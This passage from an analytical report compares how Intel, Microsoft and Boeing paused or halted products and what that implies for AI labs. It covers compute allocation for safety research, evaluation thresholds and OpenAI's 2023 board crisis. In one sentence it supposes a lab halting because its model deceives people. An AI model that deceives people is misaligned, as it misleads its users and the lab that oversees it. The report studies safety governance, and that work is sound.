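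| Execution | Mid-1985 | Mid-1986: the exit is complete | About a year |
| Restart | Not applicable | Intel did not resume production | None |

The first interval, recognition time, depends heavily on the choice of warning sign. It was about six years if counted from 1978, when Noyce came back from Japan worried about the quality of Intel's chips, but only a few months if counted from the slump of mid-1984. The later date understates the delay, since Grove wrote that the threat was visible in the early 1980s. He wondered whether he had written a management book in those years to avoid facing it.

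Intel's memory business occupied only one factory in eight, yet closing it took a year. That long exit fits the prediction that core changes are slow even when little physical work remains.

Burgelman thought the delay might have helped, because a faster exit could have changed the company more quickly than it could handle. Grove called the three years between the slump and the return to profit wasteful, and said waiting had forced Intel into harsher measures. They could both be right about different years. The microprocessor business may have needed time to grow before 1984, but Intel seems to have gained little from the arguments of 1985.

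### What slowed the decision and what sped it up

Intel's employees thought of it as a memory company. When Grove admitted at a dinner with managers at a remote site that he could imagine Intel without memory, he said "all hell broke loose." He compared two beliefs at Intel to religious dogmas. The first was that memory drove Intel's technology, because engineers perfected each new manufacturing process on DRAMs, which were easier to test, before using it for other chips. The second was that customers wanted a full range of products and would go to a competitor if Intel stopped offering one.

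The first belief had some basis, since the DRAM group led the company in manufacturing technology. That is partly why the group kept its research budget while its sales shrank. The second belief was false. When Intel told its memory customers it was leaving the business, most had already found other suppliers, and some remarked that it had taken the company a long time.

Concerns about careers also slowed the exit. Memory developers worked in a new building in Oregon, while the microprocessor designers had a corner of an old production plant. Grove hesitated to announce the exit partly because he didn't know what work the memory staff would do afterwards. The head of the memory business still could not accept the decision after months of discussion and eventually took another job. Grove explicitly ordered the successor to get Intel out of memory, but the successor stopped only new research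 and persuaded Grove to let the team finish its current projects. Grove later said emotion had led him to agree to develop a product that neither of them planned to sell.

Intel could also put off deciding whether to leave the memory business because booming microprocessor sales in 1983 and early 1984 covered its losses on memory. When the boom ended, those losses forced it to decide.

Once Grove stopped compromising, the exit went more smoothly than he had feared. The allocation rule had already shifted most of the factories away from memory. The 386, a new microprocessor, was ready for production, so the Oregon developers had something to work on. Grove found them relieved to leave a product that the company was only half committed to. Most American chipmakers left the DRAM market in 1985, which must have made the choice easier to defend.

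Polaroid also had a promising new technology, but failed to shift its business to it. The company sold instant cameras and earned most of its money from the film. It began work on digital imaging in the early 1980s and had a prototype of a high-resolution digital camera by 1992, but did not bring one to market until 1996, when it faced many competitors. It filed for bankruptcy in 2001. *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) concluded that managers' understanding of the business directed what the company searched for and which skills it built. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova, 2023) cites that study as an example of managers applying old mental models to a new technology. Polaroid's executives expected to make their profit on film or something like it, and a digital camera needs no film. Intel's executives were just as attached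 to their old model, but their factories followed a rule that didn't depend on it. Comparing two companies can't prove that the rule made the difference, especially since microprocessors were already profitable when Intel turned to them.

### From wafers to computing power

Like Intel's wafers, computing power at an AI lab is scarce, many teams want it, and someone has to divide it up regularly. It is easier to convert than a chip factory, since engineers can save a training run and give its chips to another job the same day. An allocation rule could therefore redirect a lab's computing power far faster than Intel's rule shifted its factories to other products.

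Intel's rule moved capacity towards more profitable products, so a similar rule at an AI lab would move computing power away from safety research, which brings in little or no revenue. If safety experiments replace DRAMs in the worked example and paying customers replace microprocessors, safety's allocation falls from 700 units of computing to 150 as customer demand grows from 300 to 850. This happens without anyone at the lab deciding to neglect safety, and its leaders may sincerely go on calling safety a priority, much as Intel's leaders went on calling Intel a memory company. A promise of computing power for safety, such as the one OpenAI made in 2023, can erode in the same way unless it changes the rule staff use to allocate chips every week.

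A lab could set aside a fixed amount for safety before ranking anything else. Suppose it reserves 200 of the 1,000 units, and each unit sold to customers earns $600 a month. When customers want 850 units, the lab turns away 50 units of business and gives up $30,000 a month. When they want 1,000, it gives up $120,000. The cost rises with demand, so pressure to relax the reserve will probably be strongest when the models are selling best. Intel's schedulers faced no such pressure, because their rule favoured the products that made the most money.

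In the simulation, a reserve ruined the company by protecting a declining business from evidence that the strategy was wrong. A safety reserve similarly shields an activity from commercial competition. Whether that is wise depends on whether the people who set the reserve are right about the danger.

The rule could instead respond to evidence, for example by sending a training job to the bottom of the queue when the model fails a safety test. This would be closest to Intel's rule, which worked because the accountants produced a new margin figure every month and nobody had to argue about what it meant. Safety evidence is seldom so clear. After eleven weeks of work by METR, it was still a matter of judgment whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. A lab that wants an automatic response has to agree in advance on the test, the pass mark and who can overrule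 the result.

Even with such a rule, a lab would face a harder task than Intel did. Intel was leaving a money-losing product that its customers had mostly stopped buying from it. A lab acting on a safety warning may have to stop something that works well and that customers want more of.

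## Microsoft's halt to Windows development for security in 2002

In early 2002 Microsoft stopped work on the next server version of Windows, which customers still wanted, and had about 8,500 people look for security flaws. Windows then ran on more than nine in ten personal computers, so a single flaw could expose much of the world's computing. The halt resembles a pause by an AI lab more closely than Intel's exit from the memory chip business does, although the danger came from attackers exploiting the software, not from anything the software did by itself.

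### The worms of 2001

On July 13, 2001, Microsoft learned of a worm called Code Red that was copying itself from one computer to the next. Within two weeks, it had infected more than 300,000 Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Life in the digital crosshairs*. It got in through a flaw in IIS (Internet Information Services), Microsoft's software for running websites. Microsoft had published a fix in June, but many customers hadn't installed it.

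A second worm, Nimda, appeared on the morning of September 18. That evening, Ahmad (2001) reported on the security mailing list Bugtraq that it spread through e-mail attachments, downloads from defaced websites and known flaws in IIS. Within a week, the research firm Gartner was advising companies hit by both worms to consider other web servers immediately (The Register, 2001). Gartner seldom advised clients against a particular product, according to eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS*. One insurer was already charging IIS users up to 15% more, a decision it made before Code Red, the first worm.

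Microsoft first responded by giving customers tools to lock down IIS and check for missing fixes. This treated the worms mainly as a failure by customers to maintain their systems. Steve Lipner, who managed Microsoft's response to both worms, told Stevenson in *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that the tools were a short-term measure. His group wanted to fix the way Microsoft wrote its software.

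### A plan that nobody refused

The idea of a halt came from the team building .NET, a smaller product that gave programmers a set of tools. In October 2001 the team asked Michael Howard, a security specialist, to look at some flaws they had found. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), Howard recalled that because of what they found, they decided to pause development, train everybody and search for more flaws. The .NET team had between one and two thousand people. Lipner and his colleagues proposed the same for Windows, which had close to nine thousand people and much more code, some of it old.

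They drew up a schedule in December and took it to senior managers. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, Lipner said of the approval that "nobody had ever said yes, but nobody had ever said no". Meanwhile, Craig Mundie, an executive who reported to Bill Gates, was working on a company-wide commitment to security, and Howard spent two hours explaining software vulnerabilities to Gates.

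On January 15, 2002, Gates, then chairman and chief software architect, e-mailed every employee about what he called Trustworthy Computing. He wrote that when Microsoft faced a choice between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security." The Register printed the memo and suspected a public relations exercise. This was Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, which gave some reason for doubt. But *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (Cherry, 2002) judged it more likely to succeed than the earlier two because it came from the top of the company.

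Planning for the halt had begun a month before Gates's memo, but the memo probably made the halt much easier to carry out. Lipner and Howard wrote in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005) that the work disrupted plans and schedules and would have been far more difficult without active support from top management.

### Two months without new features

In the last week of January, about four people trained 8,500 others, filling a 950-person room ten times. Feature work stopped on February 1. Program managers then reviewed their specifications, developers reviewed their code, and testers reviewed their test plans.

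They started with threat modelling, which Lipner and Howard describe as a sequence of steps carried out on one component at a time:

1. List what the component has to protect and every route by which someone could reach it.
2. For each route, work out what an attacker could do and how likely that is.
3. Choose a countermeasure, which may be a new safeguard or simply a check that the existing code is correct.
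4. Use the results to decide which code to review and test most carefully.

A component that searches files on a website, for example, can receive requests from anyone on the internet. If a request is longer than the memory set aside for it, the excess may overwrite neighbouring memory and let the sender run their own program. Code Red exploited this kind of flaw, called a buffer overrun. A developer can make the component check the length of each request. They can also run it with fewer privileges or leave it switched off unless a customer needs it, which limits the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet.

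A year later, Gates told customers in *Gates Memo* that threat analysis accounted for half of the bugs found during the halt. The sample code that came with Windows got the highest priority for review, because other companies' programmers copied it into their own products. Every file in Windows needed sign-off from an individual developer, and a database recorded who had signed. The team also changed many default settings, and Lipner got an "Access Denied" message when he tried to copy data between two of his machines.

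Lipner remembered the period as chaotic, with his staff only one step ahead of the developers. He called their early threat modelling "pretty awful" and thought trying to teach everyone to attack software had been a mistake, since most developers would never be good at it.

In February, Cherry (2002) reported in *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* that Microsoft planned to stop Windows development for one month. The halt lasted two months, or ten weeks by Gates's count, which included training. Teams working on other products, including Office and the database SQL Server, held similar halts of one to two months between March and July. Microsoft staggered the halts, so the whole company never stopped at once.

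### What the halt cost

Gates said Microsoft spent more than $200 million on Windows security in 2002. During the halt, 8,500 people worked for ten weeks, or about 1,600 person-years. If the whole $200 million went to the halt, Microsoft spent roughly $122,000 per person-year, which is plausible for an engineer at the time. The $200 million is therefore probably mostly wages, and it excludes any sales that Microsoft lost or postponed.

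Before the halt, Microsoft had already delayed the new server version of Windows from late 2001 to the first half of 2002. At the end of February 2002, it delayed the release again, to the second half of the year, citing security as one of the reasons (Galli, 2002, *Security Initiative Delays .Net Server--Again*). It later promised the release for the first quarter of 2003 and then for April (CRN, *Windows.Net Server 2003 Pushed Back To April*). The product launched as Windows Server 2003 on April 24, 2003, about ten months later than Microsoft had planned before the halt.

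The halt doesn't explain all of those ten months. In Computerworld's *Allchin updates timelines future Windows releases*, a Gartner analyst also blamed trouble with building .NET into other products. But the delay from the security work did last longer than the halt. By the end of March the engineers had listed problems but only begun to fix them, so they made most of the changes afterwards, during normal development. A final review the following winter changed the default settings again. The next version of Windows, code-named Longhorn, was delayed in turn, from 2003 into 2004, according to Redmondmag's *Windows .NET Server Delays Complicate Longhorn Schedule* (2002). Hannan, Pólos and Carroll described this sort of cascade.

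### Fewer flaws in new software, more worms in old

Microsoft announces fixes in security bulletins. It issued 62 for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, a fall of 61%, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*. In an interview Microsoft published, Howard said Windows Server 2003 had 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in its first year. Microsoft issued only one bulletin for the new version of IIS in the two years after its release, and it concerned a component that was off by default.

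Lipner and Howard had good reason to call this a success, but they thought it was too early for firm conclusions. Microsoft had no formal severity scale when Windows 2000 came out, so it had to rate Windows 2000's flaws afterwards. More people were probably looking for flaws in 2003 than in 2000, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was. The IIS result is still fairly convincing because attackers had been so interested in the older versions.

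Customers with older software saw little benefit at first. Thurrott (2002), in *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security*, counted 48 security bulletins by mid-September 2002, compared with a record 60 in all of 2001. That is a rate of about 68 a year, though the halt may have raised the number by uncovering old flaws. Microsoft was still issuing fixes at a rapid rate the week Windows Server 2003 launched, and MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003) expected no slowdown for several years.

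Worm attacks also continued. Gates sent customers a progress letter on January 23, 2003, and two days later Slammer spread across the internet through a flaw in SQL Server that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier. Blaster attacked Windows XP and Windows 2000 that August. The flaw it used was also in Windows Server 2003, so the engineers had missed it during their two-month search.

Microsoft responded with Windows XP Service Pack 2. A manager who worked on it recalled in *Programming Windows* that the original idea was to turn on the built-in firewall, which blocks unwanted connections, and ship the update. The project grew until Microsoft could have sold the result as a new version of Windows, but Jim Allchin, who ran Windows, decided to release it free, and it came out in August 2004. Microsoft thus had to divert many engineers a second time to protect the people already using its software.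 A lab that runs its models on its own servers would avoid most of that second effort.

### The Security Development Lifecycle

In 2004 Lipner's group asked Microsoft's leaders to make the new checks permanent. The meeting ended early after Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, said, "we're going to do this, and we're not going to discuss it anymore". The Security Development Lifecycle, or SDL, took effect on July 1.

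The SDL spreads the work of the halt across the life of a product. A security adviser joins when planning starts. The product team does threat modelling during design, when changes take the least work, and developers run automated tools on the code as they write it. Once the product is complete enough for outside testing, the team holds a shorter version of the 2002 halt. Two to six months before completion, a central security team that doesn't report to the product group conducts a Final Security Review. If the reviewers find a pattern of flaws, the product team is supposed to go back to the stage where the flaws arose, instead of fixing only the flaws the reviewers found.

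Microsoft made the SDL mandatory for software that handles personal data, runs in organisations or connects to a network. This exempted little except products such as games for small children. Lipner later cited an outside researcher's automated tests of Office, which found almost a hundred bugs in the 2003 version and seven in the 2010 version.

The permanent rules came nearly two and a half years after the halt, which fits the prediction that organisations move staff and money before they change their routines. The delay had some value here, because the first methods were poor and a rule written in February 2002 would have required everyone to keep using them.

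### How the commitment faded

In May and June 2023 a hacking group linked to China read the e-mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The US government asked the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, to investigate. The board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the attack and that the company's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul".

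The hackers had a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to confirm that someone has logged in. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Staff used to replace such keys by hand, but the company stopped this completely in 2021 after a large cloud outage. It had not finished building a system to replace keys automatically, or set up an alert for old ones. The key was for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let the hackers use it to open business and government accounts as well.

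The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion on June 16, using detailed logs that Microsoft sold as a premium service. Ten days later, Microsoft discovered that the hackers were using its own key. In September it published a probable explanation of the theft. It soon found that it had no evidence for part of that explanation, but didn't correct the post until March 2024. When the investigation ended, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key.

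The Board quoted Gates's 2002 memo and found that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos". Microsoft still used the SDL and had extended it to cloud services. But the SDL began as a set of rules for writing software, and many of the failures in 2023 were in running a service, where Microsoft's routines were weaker: an old key, missing logs, and inadequate checks on the computers of a company Microsoft had acquired. Other cloud companies had strengthened their login systems after attacks in 2009 and 2011, so Microsoft had had more than a decade of warning.

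The Board suggested that Microsoft consider prioritising security over new cloud features until it had made substantial security improvements, so that the two wouldn't compete for resources. This would have been similar to the 2002 halt. Microsoft instead relied on its Secure Future Initiative, announced in November 2023, and *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* pointed out that the company did not halt development of its main platforms. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, about nineteen times the labour of the 2002 halt. A rich company can evidently fund a great deal of safety work without halting development, though features and security still compete for managers' attention.

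Microsoft's latest account, the *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as close and twelve as having made significant progress, more than two and a half years after the initiative began. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant login protection covered 99.97% of the company's combinations of users and devices, and that deputy security chiefs had been put in charge of holding teams accountable. Most of these figures measure safeguards that Microsoft has installed, so they don't show whether it would now notice a stolen key before a customer did.

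### The four intervals at Microsoft

| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | July 13, 2001: Microsoft learns of Code Red | December 2001: senior managers consider halting Windows | About 5 months |
| Decision | December 2001 | Later that month: the plan goes ahead | Weeks at most |
| Execution | December 2001 | February 1, 2002: feature work stops | 1 to 2 months |
| Restart | February 1, 2002 | End of March 2002 | About 2 months |

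It is unclear where the decision ended and execution began, because nobody clearly gave the order. If Gates's memo counts as the order, the decision took about a month and execution took 17 days. Either way, 203 days passed between the first alert and the halt. Recognition took most of that time, even though the worms were in the news and customers were threatening to leave. Executives were taking the attacks seriously by the autumn, but they first saw them as a problem with how customers used the software.

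Stopping was slow partly because the organisers spent January writing courses and building the sign-off database. A lab can stop a training run in a day, but it may need weeks to prepare useful work for the people it interrupts. Microsoft had some practice, because some of Lipner's staff had worked on the .NET halt while planning the larger one. That supports the prediction that one change makes the next of the same type easier.

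### What made the halt affordable

Microsoft held more than $38 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2002, so the halt's $200 million cost was about half a percent of its reserves. The timing was also lucky, because Windows XP had gone on sale in October 2001 and no major desktop version was about to ship. The server version was a modest update to Windows 2000, and its delay would not greatly shock the industry, according to MCPmag's *News Analysis* (2002). Most customers relied on too many Windows-only programs to switch to another system over a late release.

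Web servers were the exception, because customers could switch to Apache, which was free and had a better security record, and Gartner was advising them to. This competition made the halt urgent, although Microsoft's dominance elsewhere kept the commercial cost low. Competition can therefore push a company towards safety when customers are harmed themselves and can see which product is safer.

A frontier lab lacks most of these advantages. Its rivals may release a comparable model within months, and many customers can easily switch to it. The lab can't count on selling a new model for years, as Microsoft could with Windows XP. A dangerous model may also harm people who never bought it, so customers have less reason to demand a halt than companies had after Code Red attacked their websites.

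Microsoft's engineers also knew which flaws to look for, such as buffer overruns, and could fix them and sign off on each file. A lab that halts because its model deceives people may not know how to find the cause, and it can't ask each engineer to check one part of the model and declare it safe.

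## Boeing and the 737 MAX after the first crash

Boeing and its regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had a good idea of what was wrong within days of the first 737 MAX crash in October 2018. They let the aircraft keep flying for four and a half months and grounded it only after a second crash.

The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Democratic majority's staff wrote it, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The House report's judgements are harsh, but its timeline is based mostly on e-mails, letters and FAA documents.

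### Two crashes with one cause

The 737 MAX is a more fuel-efficient version of an airliner from the 1960s. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The software relied on a single sensor that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Most pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had persuaded the FAA to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

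On October 28, 2018, a mechanic fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia with a refurbished sensor whose readings were off by 21 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down on the next flight, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain didn't record what they had done. The following morning, another crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

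On March 10, 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX just after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within six minutes, killing 157 people.

### What Boeing and the FAA knew, and when

Boeing had warnings about MCAS years before the first crash. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes a response in four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of having told the FAA. In June 2016 its engineers asked what would happen if the sensor failed and whether pilots could cope with repeated activations, but colleagues reassured them.

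Boeing had also known since August 2017 that an alert for disagreement between the two angle sensors didn't work on more than 80% of the fleet. It planned to fix the alert in 2020. Indonesian investigators concluded that the Lion Air crew lacked useful information because the alert was missing.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 6, 2018 | Boeing reminds pilots how to stop a runaway stabiliser, without naming MCAS |
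| November 7 | The FAA orders crews to follow that procedure |
| November 10 | Boeing describes MCAS to airlines, many of which have asked for details |
| November 27 | Boeing tells American Airlines' pilots that a software fix may take about six weeks |
| December 3 | The FAA completes its risk analysis |
| December 17 | Boeing tells the FAA that it did not repeat some safety analyses after redesigning MCAS |
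| January 30, 2019 | Boeing proposes that pilots need only read about MCAS |
| February 14 | The FAA's head of safety calls the crash a "one-off" in a briefing to congressmen |
| March 10 | The second aircraft crashes |
| March 13 | The FAA grounds the fleet |

An FAA manager had deleted the only mention of MCAS from the November 7 order. The agency later said an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency. But the deletion left pilots without an explanation of why the nose kept dropping.

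### What the risk analysis estimated

The FAA completed its analysis 26 days after issuing the order, according to FlightGlobal. It estimated that without a repair to MCAS, an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have 15.4 fatal accidents over its lifetime, even with the new instructions to pilots. That implied more than 2,900 deaths. The House Committee gives the lifetime as 30 years and Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives it as about 45, so the estimate works out to a fatal crash every two or three years.

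FAA officials expected new software by July 2019, so they did not intend to accept 15 crashes. The relevant risk for their decision was a crash before then, which can be estimated from the lifetime figure. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years accumulates 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15.4 crashes means one for about every 9,400 aircraft-years. Some 400 aircraft flying for seven months accumulate about 233 aircraft-years. The expected number of crashes is therefore 233 ÷ 9,400, or 0.025, which is a chance of about 1 in 40.

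This result depends heavily on the FAA's assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If everything else stays the same, the expected number of crashes rises in proportion to that share, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−expected crashes):

| Share of crews that fail | Expected crashes before July 2019 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.025 | 2.5% |
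| 10% | 0.25 | 22% |
| 50% | 1.25 | 71% |

By December 2018, two crews were known to have faced the fault in flight. One crashed, and the other had help from a third pilot. These cases gave little support to a failure rate of 1%, and Boeing's simulator test gave even less. However, two cases are too few to establish a rate, and the November instructions should have improved later crews' chances of recovering.

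In the Washington Examiner's *'Clear from the beginning'*, an FAA representative said that an unsafe condition had obviously existed, but that such analyses often overstate the danger. The 2018 analysis probably understated it. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reported that a National Academies panel recommended 13 improvements to the method in 2022, though the FAA refused to discuss the 2018 analysis with the panel. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found, according to HSToday, that the FAA's response had been in line with its usual process for assessing risk after an accident, so the process itself had allowed the fleet to keep flying.

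### Who could have grounded the fleet

Any airline could have stopped flying its own 737 MAX aircraft, and any national regulator could have closed its airspace to the plane. Boeing could have suspended deliveries and advised airlines to stop flying it. The FAA's decision carried the most weight because the agency had certified the design.

The FAA's analysts presented their estimate to a review board in Seattle on December 11. The agency has refused to tell Congress which of its senior leaders knew about the estimate. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety and the official best placed to recommend a grounding, told investigators a year later that he was not familiar with the details, so he may never have seen it.

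Bahrami defended the decision to keep the plane flying by saying that "pilots are part of the system". Boeing likewise argued that MCAS could depend on one sensor because a trained crew was the backup. Officials also thought the software would be ready soon, and Lion Air's poor safety record made it easier to blame the airline. None of these reasons was absurd, but together they led the FAA to rely on pilot responses that nobody had tested under realistic conditions, with several alarms sounding at once.

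After the second crash, China's regulator grounded the aircraft within a day, and many other regulators followed on March 12. That evening the FAA announced that it had found no basis for a grounding. The FAA wanted evidence that the aircraft was unsafe before stopping it. The other regulators had no better data, but they would not let it fly without evidence that it was safe.

The FAA got its evidence from Boeing the next morning. On a call with Bahrami, Boeing staff compared the two flight paths and described a part from the wreckage showing that the wing flaps had been up, as they must be for MCAS to activate. Bahrami went to the acting administrator's office and said they needed to ground the fleet. The grounding order came at 3 p.m.

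### Promises that narrowed the choices

Decisions Boeing made in 2011 limited its options in 2018. In January 2011 the head of its commercial aircraft division told staff that he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737 and favoured designing a new aircraft. Airbus had just launched the A320neo, a rival with more efficient engines. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. By August Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines. An analyst put the cost of that option at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

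Boeing reversed its product strategy in under eight months when a customer threatened to leave. Structural inertia theory predicts that such changes are slow, but this one was much smaller than it could have been because Boeing reused an old design.

To sell the MAX, Boeing promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to it without simulator training. It announced this publicly in July 2014, two years before the FAA made even a provisional decision on training. Managers left out a backup system for calculating airspeed, partly because it might have made simulator training necessary. An engineer who wanted to add alerts in 2014 had to consider the same risk.

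Boeing also wrote the promise into a contract with Southwest Airlines in December 2011, agreeing to pay $1 million per aircraft if pilots could not fly the old and new models interchangeably. It would also cover direct training costs beyond ten hours if the FAA required more training or a simulator. Southwest planned to have nearly 400 of the aircraft by 2026, so the payment could have reached about $400 million.

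That was a small sum for Boeing, but the shortage of simulators was a bigger problem. In January 2020 there were only 34 MAX simulators in the world, and American Airlines had one for its 4,200 737 pilots. If each pair of pilots needed a four-hour session and the simulator ran 20 hours a day, it could train ten pilots a day, and American would need 14 months to train them all.

The evidence that these promises influenced Boeing after the first crash is indirect. The strongest evidence is the letter of January 30, 2019, in which Boeing defended leaving MCAS out of the manual and proposed the lowest level of training. Accepting that MCAS needed simulator training would have meant breaking the promise to every customer at once. Boeing did not recommend such training until January 2020, more than 14 months after the Lion Air crash.

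Production targets also discouraged Boeing from pausing. In mid-2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory near Seattle, had urged the company to halt the line because overworked staff were making mistakes. He did not know of any factory defect that caused the crashes. The factory kept increasing production after the Lion Air crash, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft before the second crash. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, estimated Boeing's profit at $12 million to $15 million per aircraft, or roughly $2 billion in total. Those deliveries increased the fleet from about 240 aircraft to 387, so the delay meant that many more aircraft eventually had to be grounded.

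### A regulator that relied on Boeing's staff

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs and test results on its behalf. The programme is called Organization Designation Authorization. These employees know the product well, but the manufacturer pays them and decides their promotions.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees surveyed reported experiencing undue pressure. When a congressman asked about this in 2019, Boeing's chief executive stressed that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report it. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later reviewed how the FAA had certified the aircraft and concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that these employees were adequately independent, HSToday reported.

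Poor communication inside the FAA made this worse. Courthouse News reported that Boeing had told the FAA's flight-test staff about changes to the flight-control system, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not learn of them. The FAA did not analyze MCAS in detail itself until January 2019. Its draft review of February 8 found that Boeing had complied with the rules, although some shared assumptions could be improved. The draft was still with managers when the second aircraft crashed.

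Delegation therefore slowed the response as well as weakening the original approval. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had to learn how MCAS worked from Boeing, whose judgement was in doubt. The FAA's finding of compliance also did not show whether the aircraft was safe enough to fly that week, which was the urgent question.

### The cost of waiting

The two crashes killed 346 people, and a diver died during the recovery at the Lion Air crash site. The aircraft was grounded in the United States for 616 days. The FAA completed a 20-month review and allowed it to fly again from November 18, 2020.

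Boeing kept building the aircraft for most of that time. It cut production from 52 a month to 42 in April 2019. In January 2020 it stopped, citing the about 400 undelivered aircraft in storage and uncertainty about the FAA's approval. Boeing restarted production in May 2020.

By January 2020 Boeing put its losses from the crisis at nearly $19 billion. Even for 400 aircraft, the payment to Southwest would have been about 2% of that. Southwest was reportedly losing $67,000 a day on each of its 34 grounded aircraft, or $2.3 million a day in total.

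The repair also took far longer than Boeing or the FAA had expected. Boeing estimated about six weeks in November 2018, and the FAA allowed until July 2019, but it took nearly two years. This was partly because the grounding prompted a wider review, which found unrelated problems with the flight computers and wiring. The total risk of operating until a repair is ready depends on both the monthly risk and the number of months, and officials underestimated both.

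### The door plug and what followed

Congress tightened the certification law in December 2020, giving the FAA more control over the Boeing employees who act for it. On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The next day, the FAA grounded the affected version for about 20 days while airlines inspected the panels.

The contrast with 2018 fits the prediction that one stop makes the next similar one quicker. The later decision was also easier, because the damage was plain to see, few aircraft were involved, and inspectors could determine whether each one was safe.

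The findings about Boeing were less encouraging. In February 2024 an expert panel appointed under the 2020 law reported a "disconnect" on safety between senior managers and the rest of the company. Boeing had reorganised the unit that acts for the FAA, which gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere with the unit's staff, but managers could still retaliate against them through pay and furlough rankings. In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that workers removed four bolts from the door plug during a repair and nobody put them back. It blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and found that the FAA had not acted effectively on repeated problems with Boeing's process for removing parts.

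The FAA responded more firmly than it had in 2018. In January 2024 it capped production at 38 aircraft a month, and it did not allow 42 until October 2025. In 2019 it had also taken back the power to certify each new MAX as fit to fly, and it began to return some of that power to Boeing in September 2025. The FAA has clearly become more willing to intervene. The evidence that Boeing's own routines have changed is weaker, and rising production will test them. Boeing delivered 440 MAX aircraft in 2025 and another 395 by the autumn of 2026.

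### The four intervals at Boeing

| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | October 29, 2018: Lion Air crash | November 7, 2018: FAA emergency order to pilots | 9 days |
| Decision | November 7, 2018 | March 13, 2019: FAA orders the grounding | 126 days |
| Execution | March 13, 2019 | The same day | Hours |
| Restart | March 13, 2019 | November 18, 2020: FAA lifts the order | 616 days |

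Intel and Microsoft spent most of the time recognizing the problem. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA treated the fault as serious within nine days and had already concluded that MCAS needed a redesign. It then took four months to decide to ground the planes, and the grounding itself took hours. Recognition took six years if counted from the 2012 simulator test, but that delay was Boeing's, since the FAA apparently never saw the result.

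The quick partial response may have prolonged the decision. Once the FAA had issued instructions and Boeing had started on new software, officials could feel that they had dealt with the problem. Nobody had set a date for reconsidering or specified what further finding would require it.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

An airliner needs a certificate to carry passengers, so the FAA can ground every aircraft of a given type in the United States with one order. The country has no close equivalent for AI models, so a frontier lab mostly has to stop itself. But the lab doesn't have to deal with 387 aircraft at 59 airlines, as Boeing did. If it runs a model on its own servers, it can replace every copy in a day.

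Accident investigators also had flight recorders, wreckage and decades of failure statistics, yet one poor assumption about pilots badly distorted the FAA's estimate. An AI lab estimating the chance that harm will occur before a fix is ready will usually have less evidence, particularly if that kind of harm has never happened.

The commercial pressures are more similar. A lab may promise customers a model before its safety tests are complete, and its computing contracts can make a delay expensive, much as Boeing's training promise did. Outside evaluators also depend on the lab for access and data, as the FAA depended on Boeing. The lab's employees are likely to understand a dangerous result first, so how quickly outsiders can act will depend on whether those employees can report it without going through the managers responsible for the release.

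## OpenAI's board crisis and unmet computing pledge, 2023 to 2024

Unlike Boeing's directors, who answered to shareholders, OpenAI's directors answered to a charitable mission, and they had the legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. They dismissed him in November 2023, but five days later he was back and most of them were leaving the board. In July 2023, OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling AI that is smarter than people. The team it created for that research never received close to that share, and OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

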